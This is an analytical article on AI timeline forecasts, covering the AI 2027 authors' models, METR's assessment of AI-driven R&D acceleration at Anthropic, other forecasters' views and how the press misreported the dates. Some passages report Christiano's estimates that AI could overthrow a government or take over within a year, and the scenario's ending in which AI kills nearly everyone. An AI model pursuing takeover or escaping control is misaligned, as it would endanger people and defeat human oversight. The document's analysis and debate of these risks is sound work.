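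The starting point is much less certain. In a METR study, AI made developers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, although METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff, in an internal survey, reported an average of 4. Keeping Kokotajlo's other two estimates, the choice changes the date by more than two years:

| Uplift in August 2026 | AC arrives |
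|---|---|
| 1.04 (bottom of METR's range) | spring 2030 |
| 1.2 (top of METR's range) | spring 2029 |
| 2 (Kokotajlo's estimate) | May 2028 |
| 4 (Anthropic's staff) | autumn 2027 |

The doubling time has problems too. It comes partly from two surveys of Anthropic's staff, whose reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Taken directly, this implies a doubling about every two months. The authors lengthened that to about 3.5 months because the model in the later survey, Claude Mythos Preview, was ahead of Anthropic's usual trend. Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt. But the two surveys aren't strictly comparable, because the first figure is a median among 30 of the heaviest Claude Code users, while the second is a geometric mean, a kind of average that a few very high answers can still pull up.

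The revenue method links the leading AI company's income to a combined benchmark score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Revenue had grown tenfold with each 15-point rise in the index, which was rising by about 15 points a year. The authors extended this relationship to the revenue they guessed a company would have when AC arrived. They expected revenue growth to slow from tenfold a year to between fivefold and sevenfold. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on prices and on how much computing power a company sets aside for customers.

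All three methods gave similar dates, which AI Futures Project called "a somewhat encouraging sign". Kokotajlo was struck that the methods agreed "independently", since he had guessed the inputs without calculating the results. But the methods aren't fully independent, because all three used the same projections of computing power and research staff, and the same forecasters chose the uncertain inputs. The authors acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, and that Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before choosing his inputs for the full one.

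The authors also graded the scenario again, and the figure rose from 65 percent in February to between 70 and 90 in August. Part of the rise may have come from dropping some older predictions, including those for mid-2025 benchmark scores, which had fallen far short. They judged the scenario's account of early 2026, titled "Coding Automation", to be very accurate and its account of the middle of the year to be more of a miss. In the story, China has merged its AI companies' efforts into a national project by then, and nothing of the kind seemed to have happened.

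### The forecasts of August 2026

The team said its forecasts were only slightly earlier than its April ones. The August post also included the first full forecast by Brendan Halstead, a co-author of the new model.

| Forecaster | 10 percent chance of AC by | Median | 90 percent chance of AC by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
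| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo's median is half a year earlier than May 2028, the date his simple calculation gave. In the full model, uplift grows faster as AI takes over more of the coding, and he moved the result one month earlier to allow for the 75 percent pace. Lifland again chose a later date than the model's, to allow for undiscovered mistakes and a shortage of data. Halstead thought the model was overconfident and lowered the chance of AC by January 2030 from the model's 70 percent to 60 percent. He also worried that AI might become technically skilled faster than it became trustworthy, in which case companies would still need people to check its work.

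In August, the forecasters also clarified that their dates would from then on assume that companies develop AI as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it down. Their earlier documents had implied that they allowed for such a slowdown, although in practice some of the forecasters had assumed there wouldn't be one. This change could explain part of the difference between the April and August dates, but the forecasters didn't estimate how much.

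Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts for AC were still more than two years apart, about the same gap as in January, even though they had shared a model and most of their evidence for eight months. When a reader pointed out that their forecasts weren't converging, one of the authors called this "somewhat concerning". They also disagreed about what would follow AC, mainly because Kokotajlo expected AI's research taste to improve faster than Lifland did. Kokotajlo gave even odds that a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029. Less than three months later, Lifland and colleagues moved the likely date to 2027.

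## Why did the authors return to 2027 in November 2026, and who disagrees?

The *AI 2027* authors returned to 2027 mainly because METR, whose time-horizon data they had long relied on, found that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research far more than their models had predicted. METR published its assessment on November 5, 2026. Five days later, the authors forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would likely arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development. Many other people also moved to earlier dates that month, but some still think SAR probably won't arrive in 2027.

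### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and how much of any acceleration came from AI. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR employees worked at the company from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about 15 people and reviewed internal data on test scores, training computation, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work. METR called its access to internal data unprecedented, but it did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models, as Lorica (2026) noted in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

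The central measurement is a combined benchmark score that Anthropic calculates with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that this score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95 percent confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only one way of analysing the scores, and others gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR thought Anthropic might have understated its earlier scores, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. METR's overall judgment was "about twice as fast", though it would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

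Including the unreleased models changed this result. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, explained in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that an earlier estimate by Anthropic was about 1.7. With public models alone, he wrote, one could still argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise not changed, but the internal models' scores no longer fit that explanation.

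METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current speed-up, although other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. The 80 percent estimate is the hardest of METR's numbers for outsiders to assess because Anthropic redacted the reasons for it. METR, which had the right to disclose that redactions existed, wrote that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details about bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster.

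The public therefore has to trust METR's reading of documents that METR found ambiguous. Its team disagreed on some points, as Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR also disclosed that one team member received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the period, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Even so, METR published findings that were unflattering to Anthropic. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, and it judged that the public version of Anthropic's August report understated the acceleration.

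METR wrote that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". METR also found no bottleneck, such as a shortage of data or chips, that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year.

### How a doubling became a 1.7-fold speed-up

The AI Futures Model predicts how much AI speeds up AI progress, so the authors had to separate AI's share from METR's total. Lifland and colleagues put it at 1.7. One way to reach that figure is to take 80 percent of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, where factors add:

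2^0.8 ≈ 1.74

Starting from 1.9 instead of 2 gives 1.67. Simply crediting AI with 80 percent of the extra speed gives 1.8. The choice of arithmetic hardly matters, but the choice among METR's estimates does:

| METR estimate | Total speed-up | AI's part, at 80 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Low end of the range METR would not find surprising | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| With other developers' models included | 1.4 | 1.3 |
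| Anthropic's own index | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| High end of the range | 3 | 2.4 |

Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. The first two rows fit that estimate. The result is surprising only if the true figure is near the middle of METR's range or above it.

A 1.7-fold speed-up in overall progress would require AI to speed up researchers' work by much more than that. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence, explained why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Progress comes from better algorithms and from more training computation, and the growth in computation had not sped up. If each had supplied half of the earlier progress, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra used a range of two to three times to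 allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra used a simple model in which labour and experiments matter equally, so without more chips, doubling the rate of discovery takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so even more labour is needed. Cotra roughly estimated that AI must now be making Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive, as if each had ten days to work for every calendar day. That is close to informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who said internal models made them about 12 times as productive.

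Those numbers are far above what the *AI 2027* authors had assumed. In August, Kokotajlo's median estimate was that AI doubled the speed of software engineers, who are probably among the employees it helps most. But the calculation magnifies any error in METR's estimate. Before the adjustment for harder ideas, an AI speed-up of 1.7 gives a labour gain of about 6, while a speed-up of 1.3 gives about 2.6, which is not far from Kokotajlo's August guess.

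Cotra also thought Anthropic had already crossed a threshold in its safety policy. The threshold is met when progress reaches, or the company expects it to reach, twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. Anthropic had told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In an amended securities filing on November 10, the company said it had done so. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

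METR's result also reversed the *AI 2027* authors' February judgment that AI's contribution to research speed was well behind their scenario. *AI 2027* doesn't reach a speed-up of 1.7 until spring 2027, so a speed-up of 1.7 in autumn 2026 is five months ahead of the scenario.

### The dates that each method gives

The authors' own model had not anticipated this. Even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 or more in November 2026. The authors therefore compared it with several simpler methods:

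| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, using only runs that match METR's result | February 2027 |
| Research taste, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Coding uplift per benchmark point | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's levels of automation | late 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | sometime in 2027 |
| Labour uplift reported by staff | mid-2028 |

The straight-line method for research taste (AI's skill at choosing and interpreting experiments) assumes that AI progress continues at its recent pace, with no further help from automation. It gives July or September, depending on how the authors treat the uncertainty in its inputs.

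Two other methods extrapolate from reports from inside Anthropic. One continues the trends in a graph the company published, showing how much of its research and development AI could do at various levels of automation, and gives late 2027. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, read the graph similarly, with Claude leading internal research by mid-2027 and plausibly close to full automation by the end of the year. The labour method extrapolates the productivity gains that staff report, and gives the latest date on the list. The authors think its exponential curve may be too slow, but also that people may overestimate how much AI helps them.

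Each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index has recently brought a larger gain in coding speed than the point before. If that gain keeps growing at a steady rate, the method based on benchmark points puts SAR in December 2027. The date moves to July if AI provided no meaningful automation a year ago, because the whole speed-up would then have happened in 12 months. Davidson's model predicts superintelligence in about a year, but only if AI can keep accelerating its own progress through better software alone. In the authors' December 2025 model, only 38 percent of simulations met that condition when research taste alone improved.

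The February 2027 date needs the most caution. To get it, the authors ran their existing model many times, discarded the runs that did not match METR's estimate, and took the median of the rest. Because the model gave a 1.7-fold speed-up a very low probability, the remaining runs are unusual. In a typical one, AI already had the research taste of a median researcher in September 2026. This fits poorly with METR's report that AI could not yet contribute much on its own to the most important parts of training, though many human researchers don't either. When the authors also required the speed-up to have been only 1.2 in May 2026, the forecast moved later, because the runs that met both conditions accelerate less steeply.

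Filtering the runs also treats METR's estimate as certain. Someone who fully believed the August model would start with odds of at least 24 to 1 against a speed-up of 1.7 or more. To bring those odds to even, METR's findings would have to be at least 24 times as likely with such a speed-up as without one. METR's estimate allows for anything from 1.3 to 3, so it is probably not strong enough evidence to do that. The authors instead concluded that the model was wrong. That is reasonable because they had always expected it to contain undiscovered mistakes, but they could not establish what the mistake was and called their analysis of it "highly preliminary".

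The agreement among the methods is also weaker evidence than it looks. Most of them rely on Anthropic's benchmark scores, its automation graph or its employees' estimates of their own productivity. If Anthropic is an exception, or if its staff overrate their tools, several of the dates are too early for the same reason. The authors acknowledged that they had published in a hurry because of the urgency and that the modelling might contain errors, but they thought these were very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions.

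### What the November forecast commits the authors to

All the authors forecast that SAR will likely arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) will arrive before 2028. In the update, they describe TED-AI as AI that can automate all white-collar work.

So the group as a whole has not forecast that AGI, by its own definition, will probably exist by the end of 2027. At the low end of the range, TED-AI in 2027 is clearly less likely than not. The post's title, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", is a stronger claim than this. Still, the forecast is higher than the one behind the original scenario, when even Kokotajlo put the chance of AGI by the end of 2027 at only about 40 percent.

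The condition about a slowdown matters because the authors are campaigning for one. They call it "incredibly urgent" to pause or slow frontier development, since they think the companies are not on track to make a SAR safe and that China could probably steal the method for training it. In September, Amodei had also urged the industry to improve its models more slowly. If companies or governments acted on that advice and 2027 passed without a SAR, the forecast would be neither right nor wrong.

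### Forecasters who accept the acceleration but not the date

Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the update. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he put the chance of a SAR in 2027 below 50 percent, "but not so far under". He would be surprised, but not shocked, if there were no slowdown and nothing close to a SAR existed by the end of 2028. He thinks it is clearly a mistake to give superintelligence in 2027 no serious chance, but he also worries that some people now expect it.

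He had already expected much of what METR found. Both Anthropic and OpenAI had said that AI was speeding up their work, and he asked why people needed METR staff inside the companies to believe it. His question is a fair challenge to anyone who moved a forecast by years in one week. It also suggests that part of the November change came from evidence the forecasters had undervalued earlier, not from anything that happened in the autumn.

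His main reason for caution is mathematical. Past measurements are noisy, and when growth is accelerating, a small error in the rate of acceleration produces a large error in the date. A simple calculation shows how large. Suppose AI sped up progress by 1.7 at the start of November 2026, and the part above 1 then doubles at a fixed interval:

| Doubling time of the part above 1 | Speed-up at the end of 2027 | Progress over the 14 months, at the old pace |
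|---|---|---|
| No further growth | 1.7 | 24 months |
| 12 months | 2.6 | 29 months |
| 6 months | 4.5 | 38 months |
| 3.3 months | 14 | 73 months |

The last row extends the rise from 1.2 in May to 1.7 in November that the authors used in their stricter filter. That pace is probably too fast, since computing power for experiments can't grow at that rate. But a forecaster can't tell which row applies from two measurements six months apart, and the first and last rows differ by about four years of ordinary progress. SAR arrives in 2027 in every row if it needs only two more years of ordinary progress, but only in the last row if it needs four.

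Paul Christiano thinks AI could advance very fast, but he forecasts a different event. He heads the Alignment Research Center, ran AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, and recently joined OpenAI's board, though he spoke as a private citizen. He sees a one in three chance that, on the current course, AI will be powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, according to Patel's (2026) summary in *Paul Christiano*. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that he puts the risk of an actual AI takeover in the next year at about 10 percent. The second figure is lower because he thinks such an AI could exist without taking over.

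Christiano's one-in-three estimate is for a more capable AI than the one the *AI 2027* authors forecast, so it may be less sceptical than it sounds. An AI able to overthrow a government would have to be well beyond one that can only replace AI researchers, and the one-year period he considers ends in November 2027. He could consistently hold that SAR in 2027 is more likely than not. Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, notes that Christiano stresses how uncertain these dates are.

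Christiano bases his conclusion more on what would happen if the early date proved right than on which date is most likely. He wants companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. He argues that if a company discovered during an intelligence explosion that its AI was out of control, it could not safely stop once China had a copy. He sees a 50 percent chance of disaster if companies move as fast as they can, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*.

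### What the sceptics doubt

METR raised the most important doubt itself. Its estimate covers well-specified tasks, which a computer or a language model can grade. Research also includes messier work, such as deciding which question matters, and METR was uncertain how much of the faster progress on benchmarks carries over to that work. Kannegieter made a similar objection to Aschenbrenner's essay in 2024. This objection is harder to make now, because METR found that AI had sped up Anthropic's actual research, which includes the messy parts, but much of the evidence for that claim is redacted.

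Benchmarks are also becoming less informative. Anthropic's models score close to the maximum on more and more of them, so these tests can't measure further improvement. That could hide progress as easily as exaggerate it. Two weeks after the assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported on METR's own tests of public models and concluded that the abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

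Others object based on their own experience of using AI. One reader asked Patel whether he had "a real job" that involved using AI all day, because the reader did and saw nothing like the progress Patel described. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel agreed with much of this. He had argued for a year and a half that the models lack basic learning abilities and that this limits their usefulness, and he thinks it is wrong to believe that GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work. He still expects superintelligence by 2030, because he expects AI to improve AI.

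The reader's experience is evidence against the claim that AI can already replace most office workers, but Patel doesn't make that claim. It is weaker evidence about Anthropic, which uses stronger models than the public can, gives them far more computing power, and works mainly in programming, where AI is most capable. An accountant could see little change in 2026 while AI research doubled in speed. METR's assessment does not address whether the accountant's job would be automated soon after AI research is, which is the same question that separates SAR from TED-AI.

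### Definition or evidence?

Some of the disagreement arises because forecasters are predicting different milestones. On November 25, Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave "Minimal AGI" a 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028, as Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). That matches the top of the *AI 2027* authors' range for TED-AI, which must match top experts at virtually everything. As the word "minimal" suggests, Legg's milestone is less demanding, so he could consistently give TED-AI a much lower chance.

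His co-founder Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026). He defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. One test he proposes is whether an AI trained only on what people knew in 1911 could come up with general relativity. Counted from October 2026, his forecast runs from late 2028 to late 2029. He described himself as "updating nearer and nearer", but his 2025 forecast of three to five years also began in 2028, so he has mostly dropped the later years rather than moved closer to 2027.

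| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* authors | SAR | likely in 2027, without a slowdown |
| *AI 2027* authors | TED-AI | 35 to 65 percent before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz | SAR | somewhat under 50 percent in 2027 |
| Christiano | AI able to overthrow the government | one in three by November 2027, without a slowdown |
| Legg | "Minimal AGI" | 65 percent before 2028 |
| Hassabis | Full range of human cognitive abilities | late 2028 to late 2029 |
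| Patel | Superintelligence | by 2030 |
| Superforecasters | Better than 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | median 2047 |
| Experts | The same | median 2050 |

The last two rows come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record in forecasting tournaments. The milestone is broader than SAR, since a single occupation where AI lagged would be enough to delay it. But it isn't obviously harder than TED-AI, because beating nine out of ten professionals is easier than matching the best. Different definitions therefore can't explain most of a 20-year gap. The institute also asked forecasters to assume that the milestone arrives this century, and without that assumption their dates would be later still.

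Timing may account for part of the gap. The institute polled its panel in April and May 2026, half a year before METR's report, and some respondents may have changed their forecasts since. But that April, *AI 2027* authors Kokotajlo and Lifland forecast TED-AI in about 2029 and 2033 respectively, so the two groups were already well over a decade apart with access to the same public evidence. They differed in how much weight they gave to recent trends in AI and to the usual slowness of technology in reaching whole professions.

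The clearest comparison on a single milestone comes from a discussion between Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil in Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Erdil gives about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gives more than 50 percent. Because they are estimating the same event by the same deadline, the disagreement is real, but both men thought it was not huge and that even Erdil's figure called for a serious plan.

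Their expectations for 2027 are much further apart. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, while Erdil, whose median forecast for full automation is 2040, expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam and control a robot that folds laundry at roughly human speed.

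## How did the press turn a range of dates into one year?

Journalists usually reported that the forecasters were uncertain, but many readers would have seen the year first. The range disappeared most completely in January 2026, when several outlets reported a delay to the *AI 2027* forecast. They measured the delay from 2027, as if the forecasters had once been sure of that year.

### Coverage of the essay

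Axios summarised *Situational Awareness* in June 2024 under a headline about "AI from now to 2034" that didn't mention 2027. Before its list of ten takeaways, it warned readers that Aschenbrenner relied on "lots of speculation and projection" and that none of it was "set in stone".

Axios's list of takeaways from Aschenbrenner's essay presented 2027 as a plausible date in one item and as a settled date in the next. The earlier item kept his hedge, "strikingly plausible", and his narrow milestone, AI that can do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. The later one quoted him without either, saying that by 2027 "you're going to have something that looks more like an agent". In the essay, that prediction depends on "unhobbling", his term for removing the limits that keep models from using their full abilities.

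Axios included a "reality check", but only at the end, after all ten takeaways. It pointed out that Aschenbrenner was an AI investor, and Axios managing editor Scott Rosenberg said that most experts didn't expect AGI to develop out of the language models of the time. If those experts were right, scaling up the same kind of model wouldn't produce AGI in 2027 or any other year.

### Coverage of the scenario in 2025

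The New York Times, Vox and The Atlantic all covered *AI 2027* without putting a year in the headline, and they hardly needed one, since the scenario's title already included it. The Times called its launch-day article "This A.I. Forecast Predicts Storms Ahead". Vox described "one chilling forecast of our AI future" and asked "How realistic is it?" The Atlantic called its article that August "The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier".

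In May, the Times ran columnist Ross Douthat's interview with Kokotajlo under the headline "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination". Douthat (2025), in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, told listeners that according to his guest's forecast, "some kind of machine god may be with us" by 2027. In his fourth answer, Kokotajlo said that the scenario was a best guess and that events could go faster or slower. He said, "I'm guessing it would probably be more like 2028 instead of 2027, actually."

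Douthat joked about the extra year of human civilisation, and Kokotajlo went straight back to the story's dates. "We predict", he said, that AI will be able to automate the job of software engineers "in early 2027". He was describing the scenario he co-wrote, but anyone who missed the disclaimer would have heard this as his own forecast. Even in the disclaimer, he gave only a single year, 2028, and didn't explain that it was his median or how likely he thought 2027 was.

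Douthat's own doubts were about a later step. He would bet that factories would need five to ten years to mass-produce robot plumbers after an AI worked out how to build one, because factories need land and supply chains that people still control. Kokotajlo called that estimate reasonable but expected the process to go substantially faster.

Sympathetic coverage also made the date look firmer by dwelling on Kokotajlo's record. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, made a video about the scenario and played it before its interview with him. Its presenter introduces him as someone known for being "very early and very right" about AI, and calls the scenario a "month by month prediction".

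Alexander relied on the same record in his launch post for Astral Codex Ten. He wrote that Kokotajlo's 2021 forecasts "got it all right", then conceded some exceptions. Kokotajlo had expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to first beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. His record is a good reason to take the events in his scenario seriously but a weaker reason to trust the year, since errors of about two years would move 2027 to 2025 or 2029.

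### The postponed doomsday of January 2026

At the end of December 2025, the AI Futures Project published its new model and a website showing the model's predictions. Within days, newspapers were reporting that the predicted end of humanity had been delayed. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity", and the Daily Mirror's was "AI expert reveals exactly how long is left until terrifying end of humanity". The subheading of eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) described a doomsayer rethinking "the Timeline for Humanity's End".

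The authors had changed their dates for automated coding, AGI and superintelligence, but they had given no new date for the end of humanity. Even in the original scenario, AI kills nearly everyone in only one of the two endings, and it does so by 2030, not in 2027.

The business magazine Inc made the worst error. Sheridan's (2026) article, *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027*, opened with the claim that Kokotajlo "predicted the end of the world would happen in April 2027". In the scenario, the superhuman coder has only just arrived by then, and superintelligence is still months away. The month may come from the scenario's publication date, April 2025.

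Sheridan included other people's doubts about the forecast. Marcus called the scenario a "work of fiction", and Malcolm Murray, an AI risk expert, said AI would need far more practical skills for such a story to happen. She concluded that the arrival of superintelligence was now "far murkier" than *AI 2027* had suggested. She didn't mention that its authors were already uncertain about the timing in April 2025, when their medians for AGI ranged from 2028 to 2035.

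The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* was more careful. It described 2027 as the "most likely year" for AI to automate coding and said that humanity dies in only one outcome. About a third of the way down, it quoted Kokotajlo as saying that the authors' timelines extended past 2027 when they published.

But the Independent presented that statement as his explanation of the December model, although he had made it in November, before the model came out. The expert in its headline is Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford who isn't one of the authors and told the newspaper that he disagrees with their timeline. The dates are also confusing, because the article reports "about a three-year delay" but gives a new date of 2034 for superintelligence, seven years after 2027. A three-year delay would fit Kokotajlo's "around 2030", which was his date for AGI.

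### The three errors the authors listed

In a correction that month, the AI Futures Project sorted the mistakes into three kinds and named the outlets that had made each one. The outlets included the Washington Post, though none of the four articles listed at the top of the correction came from that paper.

| Outlet | Implied that the authors had been confident of 2027 | Compared an old most likely year with a new figure of another kind | Took Lifland's settings for Kokotajlo's view |
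|---|---|---|---|
| Guardian | yes | yes | yes |
| Daily Mirror | yes | yes | yes |
| Independent | not listed | yes | yes |
| Washington Post | not listed | yes | yes |
| Inc | yes | not listed | not listed |

The authors could have added Inc to the last two columns, since Sheridan wrote that Kokotajlo now forecast superintelligence for 2034.

The mistaken comparison is the easiest error to miss because each number in it can be correct. The authors' best-known date in April 2025 was a mode, while their best-known dates in January 2026 were medians and model outputs. The median of an AGI forecast is usually later than the mode, so switching from the mode to the median looks like a delay even if the forecast hasn't changed.

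When a forecast gives only a year, the AI Futures Project counts it as the middle of that year.

| What is compared | Earlier date | Later date | Apparent delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians for AGI, April 2025 and January 2026 | mid-2028 | December 2030 | 2.5 years |
| Lifland's medians for AGI, April 2025 and January 2026 | mid-2031 | January 2035 | 3.5 years |
| Kokotajlo's most likely year in April 2025 and his median in January 2026 | mid-2027 | December 2030 | 3.5 years |
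| Superintelligence in the scenario and in the Independent's report of the new model | end of 2027 | 2034 | 6 to 7 years |

Only the first two rows measure a change of mind. The third row is the kind of comparison the Washington Post made. Kokotajlo's delay grows by a year there because the earlier date is a mode. In the last row, the delay more than doubles.

The 2034 date was further from Kokotajlo's view than the reporters realised. It appears to be the website's default result, which used Lifland's inputs. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for AGI were four years apart that January, so confusing them could add more to the apparent delay than Kokotajlo's actual change of mind did.

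It wasn't Lifland's forecast either, because the website set every uncertain input to its median and ran the model once. A forecast from the model uses the median result of thousands of runs with varying inputs. The two methods can give dates that are years apart. Suppose a project has two independent parts that proceed side by side, and each is equally likely to take one, two or six years. If both parts take their median time, the project takes two years. But there is a 5 in 9 chance that at least one part takes six years, so the median over many runs is six years.

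Lifland's numbers show a gap in the same direction. His own median for AGI was January 2035, and the median of the model's runs with his inputs was about a year and a half later. The single run reached superintelligence in 2034, about two years before the model's median. Anyone who took both dates as forecasts would think he expected superintelligence before AGI, the less advanced milestone.

### Who was responsible for the confusion?

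The authors made some of these mistakes easy. They called the comparison error "tricky" and admitted that they hadn't displayed their old medians, or their new most likely year, prominently enough. The most visible number was the year in the title in April 2025 and the website's default in December. A reporter who read both correctly and compared them still got the wrong answer. The website explained in its top left corner whose inputs it used, but visitors could easily assume that the dates were Kokotajlo's, because he leads the organisation and is its best-known forecaster. After the articles appeared, the authors changed the default to his inputs.

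They have much stronger grounds to complain about the claim that they were confident of 2027. The scenario's first footnote, Alexander's launch post and the Douthat interview had all contradicted it by May 2025. The Independent's article shows that a reporter could find and print the hedge that January.

In the comments on its correction, the AI Futures Project said it had written to the contact address of each publication. Only one replied, and it denied that anything was wrong with its article. A reader suggested that forecasters use a standard set of words for probabilities. That might have helped with Aschenbrenner's "strikingly plausible", which one reader could take to mean 20 percent and another 60 percent. But it wouldn't have prevented the main error in January, when the reporters had exact dates and compared the wrong ones.

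### From "delayed" to "as soon as next year"

The press kept using 2027 after the reports of a delay. In February, Fortune (2026) reported that Tristan Harris, a former Google employee who campaigns on the risks of AI, acknowledged that most industry leaders believe AGI could arrive as soon as 2027. "Could" and "as soon as" make the claim hard to disprove, but "most" is doubtful, because in 2025 Hassabis had given a range that started in about 2028, and Altman had said only that AGI would probably come before January 2029.

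The news reversed in November 2026. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) appeared on the military news site Defense One nine days after the authors returned to 2027. The rest of its headline was "Experts say superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as next year". "May" conveys the uncertainty better than most of the January headlines did. The headline is even cautious about Kokotajlo's view, since he expects superintelligence in 2027, but it overstates the group's forecast, because the authors agreed only that a superhuman AI researcher was likely that year.

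Defense One also explained the change better. Its summary line was about AI speeding up research, the finding that had moved the forecast. In January, by contrast, Sheridan linked the later dates to a growing recognition of how uneven AI's abilities are. She had some basis for this, because Kokotajlo had said that events were moving somewhat slower than in the scenario. But the new model's later dates came mostly from corrections to the forecasting methods.

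A headline can include a probability as well as a year. The title of Constantin's article on Christiano's forecast that month gave the event (an AI takeover), the deadline (next year) and the probability (about 10 percent). Digg's headline did the same for Legg's forecast of a 65 percent chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028. Both had an advantage over the reporters who covered *AI 2027* in 2025, because Christiano and Legg had each given one probability for one event. The *AI 2027* authors' own title for their November update was firmer than Defense One's "may".

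### How scholars and essayists have used the dates

Longer, more considered writing has not always preserved the uncertainty. The New Atlantis, a journal of essays on technology and society, quoted Aschenbrenner's phrase "strikingly plausible" and added that it was "quite possible that he is wrong". In the same paragraph, it suggested that even "an unlikely but dangerous outcome" deserves attention, then described him as arguing that AGI "will likely be here soon". A reader could conclude that AGI was plausible, unlikely or likely. Kannegieter's critique for a national security audience kept more of the caveats but described the milestone more broadly.

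A more radical criticism is that vague dates help the people who promote AGI. In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) distinguishes ordinary hype, a short burst of excitement about a product or breakthrough, from what he calls deep hype. In deep hype, promoters promise to transform civilisation at some undefined future point, so nobody can check the promise now, and investment can continue for much longer than ordinary excitement would last.

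He argues that AGI's promoters present it as both near and far away. Saying it is near presses governments to support it quickly and investors to invest before they miss out, while saying it is far away protects the promoters from blame when it fails to appear. In his view, their changing timelines often reflect funding cycles and competition between companies, and the result is an "ever-receding technological horizon".

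Some of the forecasts Belsunces Gonçalves cites fit this description. Almost no outcome could disprove Amodei's statement that powerful AI could come as early as 2026, or much later. But the earliest example does not fit. In 2011 Legg gave AGI a 50 percent chance by 2028, which is close to his November 2026 forecast for "Minimal AGI". Legg may have lowered his standard for AGI in between, but the date has not moved later in 15 years. Belsunces Gonçalves also supports the link to funding only by listing forecasts, without comparing their dates with those of funding rounds.

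His theory fits Aschenbrenner better than it fits the *AI 2027* authors. Aschenbrenner's investment fund gave him the kind of financial interest that the theory describes. The *AI 2027* authors work for a nonprofit and want companies to slow down. They also accepted short-term accountability by making predictions for particular months and grading themselves on the results. The theory does point to a real difficulty with their probabilities, though. If AGI doesn't arrive by the end of 2027, that won't prove wrong either a forecaster who gave it a 40 percent chance or one who gave it 10 percent. Many such forecasts are needed to tell which of them was better calibrated.

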